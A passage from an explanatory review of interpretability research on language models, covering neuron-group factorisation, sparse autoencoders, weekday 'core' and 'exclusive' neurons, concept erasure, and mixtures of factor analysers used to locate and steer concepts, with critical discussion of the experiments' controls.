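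At each step, the algorithm also keeps only the largest 1% of the loadings in each column of Z, by absolute value, and sets the rest to zero. This leaves each factor with a group of about 143 of the 14,336 inner neurons in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B. For GPT-2 Small, which has smaller layers, Shafran and colleagues kept 5%. A neuron can have nonzero loadings in several columns, so groups can overlap.

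To see what a group does to the output, let z be its column of Z, and let W_V be the matrix with the output vectors vᵢ as its columns. Then

f = W_V z

is the vector that the group adds to the token's list when the factor has a strength of 1. Multiplying f by the matrix that the model uses to compute its logits gives the factor's direct effect on every token. Suppose one unit of activation in neuron 1 raises the logits for both "Monday" and "Tuesday" by 1, while one unit in neuron 2 raises "Monday" by 0.5 and lowers "Tuesday" by 1. A factor with loadings of 2 and 1 raises "Monday" by 2.5 and "Tuesday" by 1. This calculation ignores anything that later layers do with f, so it is only a prediction of the factor's full effect.

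Y shows which texts produced each factor. In Llama-3.1-8B, one factor was strongest on forms of the word "resonate", and another on phrases about establishing or implementing something, such as police enacting curfews. A user can therefore name a factor from the texts in Y, the tokens that f promotes, or both.

### Sparse autoencoders

The main rival method is the sparse autoencoder. It is meant to deal with polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts and which Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, describe as a key barrier to interpretation. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form. An encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list s, and a decoder uses s to reconstruct x:

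s = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec s + b_dec

Here σ is a nonlinear function, and training adjusts the weights W and constants b. The training objective penalises both reconstruction errors and the use of too many entries of s at once. Researchers call the entries features. A sparse autoencoder can have far more features than there are neurons, as the superposition account requires.

The two methods also differ in what they make sparse. A sparse autoencoder limits the number of features active at each token, but a feature may involve every neuron in the layer. Shafran and colleagues limit the number of neurons in each factor, so each factor corresponds to a definite group of neurons.

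### Detecting concepts

Shafran and colleagues fitted 100 to 400 factors to only 200 sentences, which GPT-4o-mini had written to illustrate 20 concepts. They then checked whether the factors responded to the same concepts in new sentences. For each factor, GPT-4o-mini described what its strongest tokens in Y had in common, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five on an unrelated topic. For each sentence, Shafran and colleagues recorded the highest cosine similarity between the factor's loadings and the activations at any token. The score is

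log (average for fitting sentences / average for unrelated sentences)

It is zero if the factor responds equally to both kinds of sentence, and about 0.69 (using natural logarithms) if the factor responds twice as strongly to the fitting ones.

Over 75% of the factors scored above zero, whereas about half would if their descriptions were meaningless. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average score was 2.99 in the first layer, 0.81 in layer 12, 2.35 in layer 18 and 0.48 in the last layer. The test is rather lenient because the other sentences are on unrelated topics. A factor that responded to any mention of time could pass as a factor for Mondays. Including sentences about Tuesdays would reveal the mistake.

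The scores were about as good as those of large, publicly available sparse autoencoders trained on MLP outputs. They were better than those of small autoencoders that Shafran and colleagues trained on the same 200 sentences, with 100 features each. But the small autoencoders trained poorly on so little data. With a weak sparsity penalty, their features were active too often, and with a strong one, many were never active. The comparison therefore shows only that the factorisation works better with little data.

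### Steering the model's text

Steering tests whether a group of neurons that responds to a concept also influences the output. The experimenter amplifies the group's activity while the model generates text, then checks whether the text becomes more related to the concept.

Shafran and colleagues had the models continue the phrase "I think that" while amplifying each factor at seven strengths. They set each strength to change the model's predictions by a given KL divergence, so that every method disturbed the model by the same amounts. Some factors suppress a concept, so they also tried each factor with its sign reversed. They generated eight continuations at each of the 14 settings, for 112 texts per factor. GPT-4o-mini rated each text from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept and, separately, on fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either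 is low, and they used the score from each factor's best setting.

They compared the factors with sparse autoencoders and with difference-in-means, a supervised method. Difference-in-means averages the model's representations over 72 sentences that express a known concept and subtracts the average over 72 neutral sentences. The factorisation steered the model better than the autoencoders in every layer tested, and often matched or beat difference-in-means. The table shows its average scores in Llama-3.1-8B for three group sizes.

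| Loadings kept per factor | Layer 0 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 23 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

Smaller groups steered the text slightly better, so the neurons with the largest loadings seem to produce most of the effect. But even the best layer averages only 0.45 out of a maximum score of 2. Most factors steer the text weakly, or make it less fluent when they steer it strongly.

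The comparison with difference-in-means also favours the factorisation in later layers, where GPT-4o-mini based each description on the tokens that f raises or lowers most instead of on the texts in Y. A factor can then score well simply by producing the words its description came from. The same applies to the autoencoders, but difference-in-means has to reach those words indirectly, through sentences written from the description. Shafran and colleagues do not report steering with random groups of neurons. Steering with random groups, described in the same way, would show how much of the score comes from this circularity and from choosing the best of 14 settings.

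### Core and exclusive neurons

In the most informative experiment, Shafran and colleagues fitted factors to 200 sentences about dates and units of time, and found one factor for each day of the week. They then counted how many of the most strongly loaded neurons each pair of factors shared.

The factors for the seven days of the week all shared a set of neurons, which can be called core neurons. Monday to Friday had further neurons in common, as did Saturday and Sunday, and each day also had neurons that it shared with none of the other six. The day factors shared few neurons with randomly chosen factors for other concepts, so a few neurons that load on every factor don't fully explain the overlap.

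To test what these neurons do, Shafran and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large the prompt "I think that" and amplified either the core neurons or one day's exclusive neurons. Each column of the table shows how much amplifying one set of neurons changed the logit for each day.

| Logit | Mon only | Tue only | Wed only | Thu only | Fri only | Sat only | Sun only | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
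| "Monday" | 2.0 | −3.3 | −2.7 | −0.9 | −2.9 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 5.8 |
| "Tuesday" | −0.8 | 0.5 | −3.2 | −1.0 | −2.8 | −0.7 | −1.7 | 5.7 |
| "Wednesday" | −1.0 | −2.2 | 2.5 | 0.6 | −2.7 | −0.1 | −1.6 | 5.4 |
| "Thursday" | −1.2 | −2.4 | −2.7 | 4.5 | −1.6 | −0.7 | −2.0 | 5.8 |
| "Friday" | −0.8 | −2.4 | −4.3 | −0.1 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −0.8 | 6.0 |
| "Saturday" | −1.1 | −3.2 | −3.2 | −1.7 | −1.9 | 2.4 | −0.8 | 5.4 |
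| "Sunday" | −0.1 | −2.8 | −2.7 | −0.5 | −2.6 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 |

The core neurons raised all seven days by similar amounts. Each day's exclusive neurons raised that day and lowered the other days in 40 of 42 cases. The exceptions were Thursday's neurons, which slightly raised Wednesday, and Saturday's, which raised Sunday.

Exclusive neurons can thus work mainly by suppression. Tuesday's exclusive neurons raised "Tuesday" by only 0.5 but lowered "Monday" by 3.3. This difference of 3.8 multiplies the probability of "Tuesday" relative to "Monday" by about 45. If the effects of core and exclusive neurons add up, which may not hold exactly because later layers are nonlinear, amplifying both would raise "Tuesday" by 6.2 and the next-highest day, "Friday", by 3.6. The core neurons would make the model likely to name a weekday, and Tuesday's exclusive neurons would determine which one.

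The differences within each column are more reliable than the signs, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged and the table covers only the seven days of the week. If amplifying Tuesday's neurons lowered every token's logit by 2, the apparent suppression of the other days would mostly reflect that uniform shift. Confirming that the core neurons favour days of the week in particular would also require a comparison with words like "January" or "table". The evidence for the exclusive neurons doesn't have this problem, since each set raised its own day's logit by at least 1.7 more than any other day's, enough to multiply the odds of its own day over any other by about 5.5.

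The exclusive neurons in the table also seem to reflect which days are close together, as well as distinguishing between them, a pattern that Shafran and colleagues do not discuss. They chose units of time partly because earlier work had found that GPT-2 represents the weekdays in a circle, with each day next to the one that follows it. In six of the seven columns for exclusive neurons, the day with the second-highest value is a neighbour of the column's own day, such as Sunday for Monday. In the Wednesday column, three days tie for second place, and one of them is a neighbour. This would be very unlikely by chance.

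### One group per concept

The weekday neurons closely match the definition of a distributed representation, since each day involves many neurons and the core neurons help represent all seven days. They also have the structure that Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart imagined for apes, with one subpattern shared across the group and another that distinguishes each member. Neurons that serve several concepts need not be polysemantic in the sense of having unrelated meanings, because the core neurons seem to have one coherent meaning that is broader than any single day.

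This is a problem for any method that looks for a separate group for each class. A rule that gives each neuron a single factor must either assign the core neurons to one day, which would be arbitrary, or put them in a separate group for weekdays in general, leaving Monday's group with only the neurons that distinguish it from other days. If groups can overlap, deleting Monday's whole group would also remove the core neurons and probably affect every weekday. A similar overlap could explain the damage to both fours and nines in Kerby and colleagues' classifier. To help test this, one could delete the neurons that the groups for 4 and 9 share, and separately delete the rest of the group for 4.

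The method does not determine how many factors there are. Suppose a core neuron and a Monday neuron have activations of 3 and 2 at the word "Monday", and the core neuron and a Tuesday neuron have the same activations at "Tuesday". The data can be reproduced exactly by two overlapping factors, one per day, or by three factors that do not overlap, one for days in general and one for each day's exclusive neuron. The chosen number of factors and the limit on loadings influence which version the algorithm finds, but in both, the core neuron is active for both days. The finding that weekdays share neurons is therefore more robust than the finding that each day has one factor.

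Groups are still needed with sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) grouped autoencoder features that tend to be active together. These groups captured concepts more fully than single features did, and removing or amplifying a group changed the model's outputs predictably.

### Factorising the factors

Shafran and colleagues also looked for broader concepts by factorising Z itself. If Z ≈ Z₁Y₁, where Z₁ has fewer columns, then

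A ≈ Z₁Y₁Y

and each original factor becomes a non-negative combination of broader ones. They repeated this with 400, 200, 100 and 50 factors, then adjusted all the matrices together to reduce the reconstruction error. In GPT-2 Small, factors for single weekdays merged into broader ones. One of these responded to Saturday, Sunday and the word "weekend", and others covered the middle or end of the week. At the top was a factor for days of the week in general. Sparse autoencoders show the reverse effect, called feature splitting, in which one feature of a small autoencoder corresponds to several features of a larger one.

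Some merging is inevitable when the number of factors shrinks, so the hierarchy might come from the method rather than the network. To check, Shafran and colleagues used 873 sentences about 50 everyday nouns and things related to them, such as cars and tyres. They fitted 500 factors (the "children"), reduced them to 200 broader "parents", and amplified parents and children separately. For each child, they took the ten tokens whose logits rose most. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 46% of these tokens were also among the 50 that the child's parent raised most, compared with 5% when unrelated factors replaced the true parents. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 37% and 0%. Different children of the same parent promoted almost entirely different tokens.

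This comparison is weaker evidence that the hierarchy belongs to the network than Shafran and colleagues claim. The algorithm chooses parents so that the children can be rebuilt from them, so a parent's loadings should resemble its children's. Even the average of two unrelated factors would probably promote many of the same tokens as each factor does. A better control would merge randomly chosen factors and measure how well the merged factor covers them. The weekday experiment is more convincing because it tested the shared and exclusive neurons separately.

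### Deletion and scale

Amplifying a group shows that it can influence the output, but doesn't show that the model needs it. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) come closer to an ablation test in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, where they tried to erase 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter and the Second World War, from two language models. One of their methods finds semi-non-negative factors in the MLP activations and changes the MLP weights so that the layers no longer produce the directions linked to the concept. The table shows the models' accuracy on four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%.

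| Model | Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | The erased concept | 84.4% | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Similar topics | 92.4% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | General knowledge | 65.0% | 58.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | The erased concept | 73.3% | 43.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | Similar topics | 89.2% | 69.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | General knowledge | 54.2% | 48.4% |

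The models depend on the factors, and the damage is greatest for the target concept. It also extends to neighbouring topics, such as other fantasy novels when the target is Harry Potter. This would be expected if related concepts share core neurons, but it is weak evidence for that because two erasure methods that do not use neuron groups harmed similar topics almost as much. One of them, which fine-tunes Llama until its representations of the concept become random, cut accuracy on the concept to 22.8% and left accuracy on similar topics at 78.0%, so it was more thorough and more selective than the neuron-group method. Erasing only the exclusive neurons would test the core-neuron explanation directly, but Suslik and colleagues do not report doing this.

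In the original study, Shafran and colleagues say their work is limited by the small number of factors (fewer than 500) and the lack of a rigorous comparison of ways to initialize and run the algorithm. Different starting points can lead to different solutions. Three ways of choosing them gave similar average scores but may still have found different neuron groups.

Computer memory also limits the scale of tests. *DUNE* (2026) compared semi-non-negative factorisation with another method but had to restrict it to 400,000 tokens, because the algorithm keeps the strengths for every token in memory at once. That is still far more text than 200 sentences, so larger tests are feasible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a survey with Shafran and Geva among its authors. It concludes that the method can compete with sparse autoencoders in small tests, but that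 systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited. It adds that supervised methods often beat autoencoders at detecting and steering known concepts, so outperforming an autoencoder is a fairly modest achievement.

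## Local factor analysis of language model activations

The factorisation in the previous section found the neurons for each weekday in 200 sentences about dates and times. Ordinary text covers far more subjects, and neurons that vary together in film reviews may not do so in medical articles. Kerby and colleagues dealt with this problem in digit images by fitting separate factors to each image cluster. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran and colleagues took a similar approach with two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, on a far larger scale. They used mixtures of factor analysers, which Zoubin Ghahramani and Geoffrey Hinton described in 1996.

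### Regions with their own factors

The method divides the space of activations into K regions, each with its own centre and factors. An activation x in region k is

x = μₖ + Wₖzₖ + ε

Here μₖ is the centre, Wₖ contains the loadings, and zₖ contains the values of the factors. The noise ε has the same diagonal covariance Ψ in every region, so the covariance within region k is Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ. The probability that x belongs to region k follows from Bayes' theorem:

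Rₖ(x) = πₖ N(x | μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(x | μⱼ, Cⱼ)

N is the Gaussian density and πₖ is the overall share of activations in region k.

The probability that an activation belongs to a region depends on the region's shape as well as its distance. Suppose there are two neurons and two equally common regions, each with one factor and a noise variance of 1. The first region has its centre at (0, 0) and loadings of 3 and 0. The second has its centre at (6, 0) and loadings of 0 and 3. An activation of (4, 0) is twice as far from the first centre as from the second, but the formula gives the first region a probability of 0.77 because that region extends further along the first neuron's axis. The best estimate of the first region's factor is 1.2, so within that region the model represents the activation as the centre (0, 0) plus an offset of (3.6, 0) and noise of (0.4, 0).

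Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions at two depths in each language model, with ten factors per region. They used 100 million activations from The Pile, a large collection of text. They chose the starting centres by running k-means on a sample of four million activations, and set the starting loadings at random. They then used gradient descent to adjust the centres, loadings, noise variances and shares together to make the recorded activations as probable as possible.

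The activations come from the residual stream, the list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token. In this section, "neuron" therefore means one coordinate of that list, not a unit inside an MLP.

### How the design differs from Local CorEx

| | Local CorEx | Mixture of factor analysers |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for the division | Pixels | Activations |
| Timing of the division | Before fitting the factors | Together with the factors |
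| Number of parts | 20 for the digit classifier | 1,000 to 32,000 |
| Membership | One image cluster per image | A probability for every region |
| Rule favouring one factor per neuron | Yes | No |
| Information about the output | Logits added before the fit | None |
| Unit of explanation | Neurons ranked for each factor | The region's centre and subspace |

Dividing activations instead of pixels is less likely to separate inputs that the network treats alike. Learning the regions and factors together also lets a region include distant activations that its factors explain well, as in the example above.

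A region's centre, μₖ, also includes the activations of neurons that have the same high activation throughout the region, which a local fit in Local CorEx would miss. However, the fit does not connect regions with outputs, so a researcher has to do this afterwards, for example by moving an activation towards the centre and checking which tokens become more likely.

### Neuron groups or subspaces

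The model has no rule that favours one factor per neuron, so a neuron can have large loadings on all ten factors and in thousands of regions. This suits a distributed representation, but it also means that each region's factors can be rotated without changing the model's fit. Shafran and colleagues therefore interpret each region's centre and the subspace spanned by its ten factors, rather than the individual factors.

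Because the factors can be rotated, their loadings don't give a researcher a unique division of neurons into groups. Rotation doesn't change the sum of a neuron's squared loadings over all the factors in a region. In the four-neuron example at the beginning, this sum is 0.81 for every neuron both before and after the 45-degree rotation. A researcher could use it to rank the neurons that vary most with the region's factors, but not to decide which of them belong together. Applying varimax within each region would produce groups, but only by assuming that the right groups have few large loadings. Shafran and colleagues neither rank neurons by this sum nor apply varimax.

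A subspace can separate concepts that use the same neurons. Suppose one concept raises neurons A and B together, and another raises A while lowering B. Each concept uses both neurons, so deleting the pair removes both concepts. An activation of (3, 1) is the sum of (2, 2), which belongs to the first concept, and (1, −1), which belongs to the second. Removing only (2, 2) leaves the second concept intact.

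*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from InceptionV1, an image classifier with a well-known set of neurons that detect curves, each responding to a narrow range of orientations. Fel and colleagues trained a variant of the sparse autoencoder in which each feature is a small subspace instead of a single direction. One subspace covered curves of every orientation, and the position within it indicated the orientation. They conclude that the curve neurons each capture part of a single structure.

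This is a simpler account of what the layer represents, but the next layer still receives the activations of individual neurons. Neuron groups therefore remain useful for tracing or cutting the connections that produce an output. They are less useful in the residual stream, whose coordinates are not special in the way that neurons inside an MLP are.

### What the regions contain

Shafran and colleagues sampled regions and had GPT-5-mini label each one from its most typical texts. Narrow regions centre on one word or pattern, such as the token "National", while broad regions cover a theme, such as film genres. Increasing the number of regions made more of them narrow in Gemma, but most stayed broad in Llama even with 32,000 regions.

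Moving an activation to the centre of the film region promoted words like "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom". Adding one of the region's factors promoted "detective" and "spy", and adding another promoted "television" and "series". Factors in narrow regions more often reflected form, such as punctuation or capital letters, while those in broad regions more often reflected meaning.

The labels for factors are less reliable than those for regions. Human annotators agreed perfectly on whether a region was broad or narrow, but their agreement on factors was only 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The labels also describe individual factors, whose directions depend on an arbitrary rotation. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge this problem for their examples of promoted words, which they offer only as qualitative evidence.

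Concepts often extend over several regions. For instance, one neighbourhood in Llama has separate regions for happiness and surprise, which together form a broader area for emotions. Shafran and colleagues took 670 regions from the 8,000-region mixtures and asked GPT-5-mini how many of each region's three nearest neighbours shared its theme. At least one did for 61% of the regions, at least two for 36%, and all three for 20%, so about 39% of all neighbours shared the theme. They do not report the rate for randomly chosen pairs of regions, so it is unclear how much of this the judge's leniency could explain.

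They also measured how accurately each method reconstructs activations from Wikipedia. The table gives mean squared errors, which are comparable only within a row.

| Model and layer | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture, 1,000 regions | Mixture, 32,000 regions | K-means, 32,000 centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
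| Llama, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

The paper states that the autoencoders had lower errors in every setting, but its figures show that the largest mixture had lower errors than the autoencoders in two of the four layers. K-means, which replaces each activation with the nearest centre, had errors 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as those of a mixture of the same size. The factors therefore capture a real part of the variation within regions.

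The mixtures scored 0.96 and the autoencoders 0.29 on another measure, the share of a reconstruction that people can interpret. This gap may overstate the mixtures' advantage, because the measure weights each part by its length and a mixture has only two parts, a centre and an offset. If the centre has length 10 and the offset has length 3, an interpretable centre alone gives a score of 0.77. The two methods also had to pass different tests of interpretability.

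### Locating information that the model uses

The MIB benchmark tests causally whether part of an activation encodes a particular piece of information. Its RAVEL tasks concern facts about places, such as continent, country and language. The experimenter replaces part of the activation for one city with the corresponding part for another. If that part encodes only the continent, the model should change its answer about the continent but not about the language. The MCQA task applies the same test to the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question.

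Shafran and colleagues trained separate, much smaller mixtures for this, with 25 to 250 regions. They then used a supervised method, Desiderata-Based Masking (DBM), to choose which centres and factors to replace. The DBM column in the table gives the scores when the same method chooses among the model's own coordinates, so it is a supervised search for a group of neurons, while DAS is a supervised search for a subspace. All scores are percentages.

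| Model and task | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
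| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat the autoencoder on all eight tasks and DBM on five. Part of its lead may come from the fact that Shafran and colleagues report the best combination of settings. Of the two supervised methods, DAS beat DBM on every task, by 8.5 points on average, so in the residual stream a subspace isolates this kind of information better than a set of coordinates does.

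In further tests on Gemma that used the centres without the factors, scores on the three RAVEL tasks hardly changed, but the MCQA score fell from 80% to 39%. This suggests that facts like a city's continent determine which region an activation falls in, while the position of an answer appears only as variation within regions. Local CorEx ignores the centres, so it would probably miss facts like a city's continent.

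Dividing the activation space into regions may not be necessary for either RAVEL or MCQA. One factor model fit to all the data matched the mixture on RAVEL but reached only about 35% on MCQA in both language models. Shafran and colleagues take the MCQA result as support for local factors. But PCA, which also fits one set of directions to all the data, scored 77.9% and 74.3% on MCQA. The single model had only as many factors as one region of the mixture, so it may have scored poorly on MCQA because it had too few.

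### Steering towards a region

To steer a model's text, Shafran and colleagues move the activation part of the way to a region's centre:

x ← (1 − α)x + αμₖ

They tested 250 random centres from each mixture with the prompt "I think that" and scored concept and fluency much as in the previous section. In Gemma, the median score was about twice that of sparse autoencoders. In Llama, it was about a third higher overall, but layer 8 was an exception. Scores rose because the outputs expressed the concept more strongly, although they were usually somewhat less fluent. Adding more regions did not consistently improve the results. Prompting the model to discuss the concept worked better than any unsupervised method, as did ReFT-r1, a supervised method.

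The steering experiment uses only the centres, so it doesn't test the local factors. Comparing it with steering towards k-means centres would show whether fitting the factors improved the centres.

An independent test gave mixed results. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) steered four models towards six concepts that have many instances, such as animals, countries and days of the week. They trained their own mixtures with 9,000 regions and chose one region per concept. They moved activations towards random points in that region's subspace, so this test does use the factors. The score, out of 2, combines the presence of the concept, fluency, adherence to the user's instruction and the variety of instances mentioned.

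| Model | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture | Factor analysis of concept data | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.99 | 1.40 | 1.58 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.25 | 0.92 | 1.45 | 1.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.12 | 0.84 | 1.23 | 1.71 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.89 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.61 |

The mixture scored higher than the autoencoder in two models and lower in the other two. Ordinary factor analysis scored higher than the mixture in three, but it had the advantage of using data that Appapogu and colleagues had collected for each concept, while the mixture had to find its regions in general text. Choosing a single region may also have lowered the mixture's scores, since concepts often extend over several. For days of the week in Llama, the mixture scored only 0.32, compared with 1.40 for the autoencoder.

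The centre mattered here too, as factor analysis and similar methods did worse in all four models when the points lay around zero instead of the concept's average activation. In Gemma-3-1B, random points around that average scored 1.39 without any factors. The same procedure scored at most 0.63 in the other three models, where the choice of directions evidently mattered more.

### Several concepts at once

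A mixture assumes that each activation comes from one region. The probabilities Rₖ(x) express uncertainty about which region that is, not the presence of several concepts. If a text can have any of 20 subjects and any of 20 styles, a mixture needs up to 400 regions to represent every combination, while a method that adds parts together needs only 40.

Fel and colleagues demonstrated the problem on artificial data, where each activation was the sum of points from a few known shapes. The mixture recovered only 38% of the variance of each shape's contribution, compared with 93–97% for their own subspace method. When they kept the subspaces the mixture had learned but added their contributions together, recovery rose to 88%. So the mixture had found most of the right subspaces, and its main error was treating them as alternatives. They built the data to be additive, so we can't tell from this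 experiment how often the error occurs in language models. But several subpatterns are also present at once in the distributed code that Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart imagined for apes.

Mixtures also depend on their training text. Shafran and colleagues warn that a mixture may assign an unusual activation to the nearest region even if that region describes it badly. Adding regions can cover the training data more finely but does not guarantee a good fit to kinds of text missing from it.
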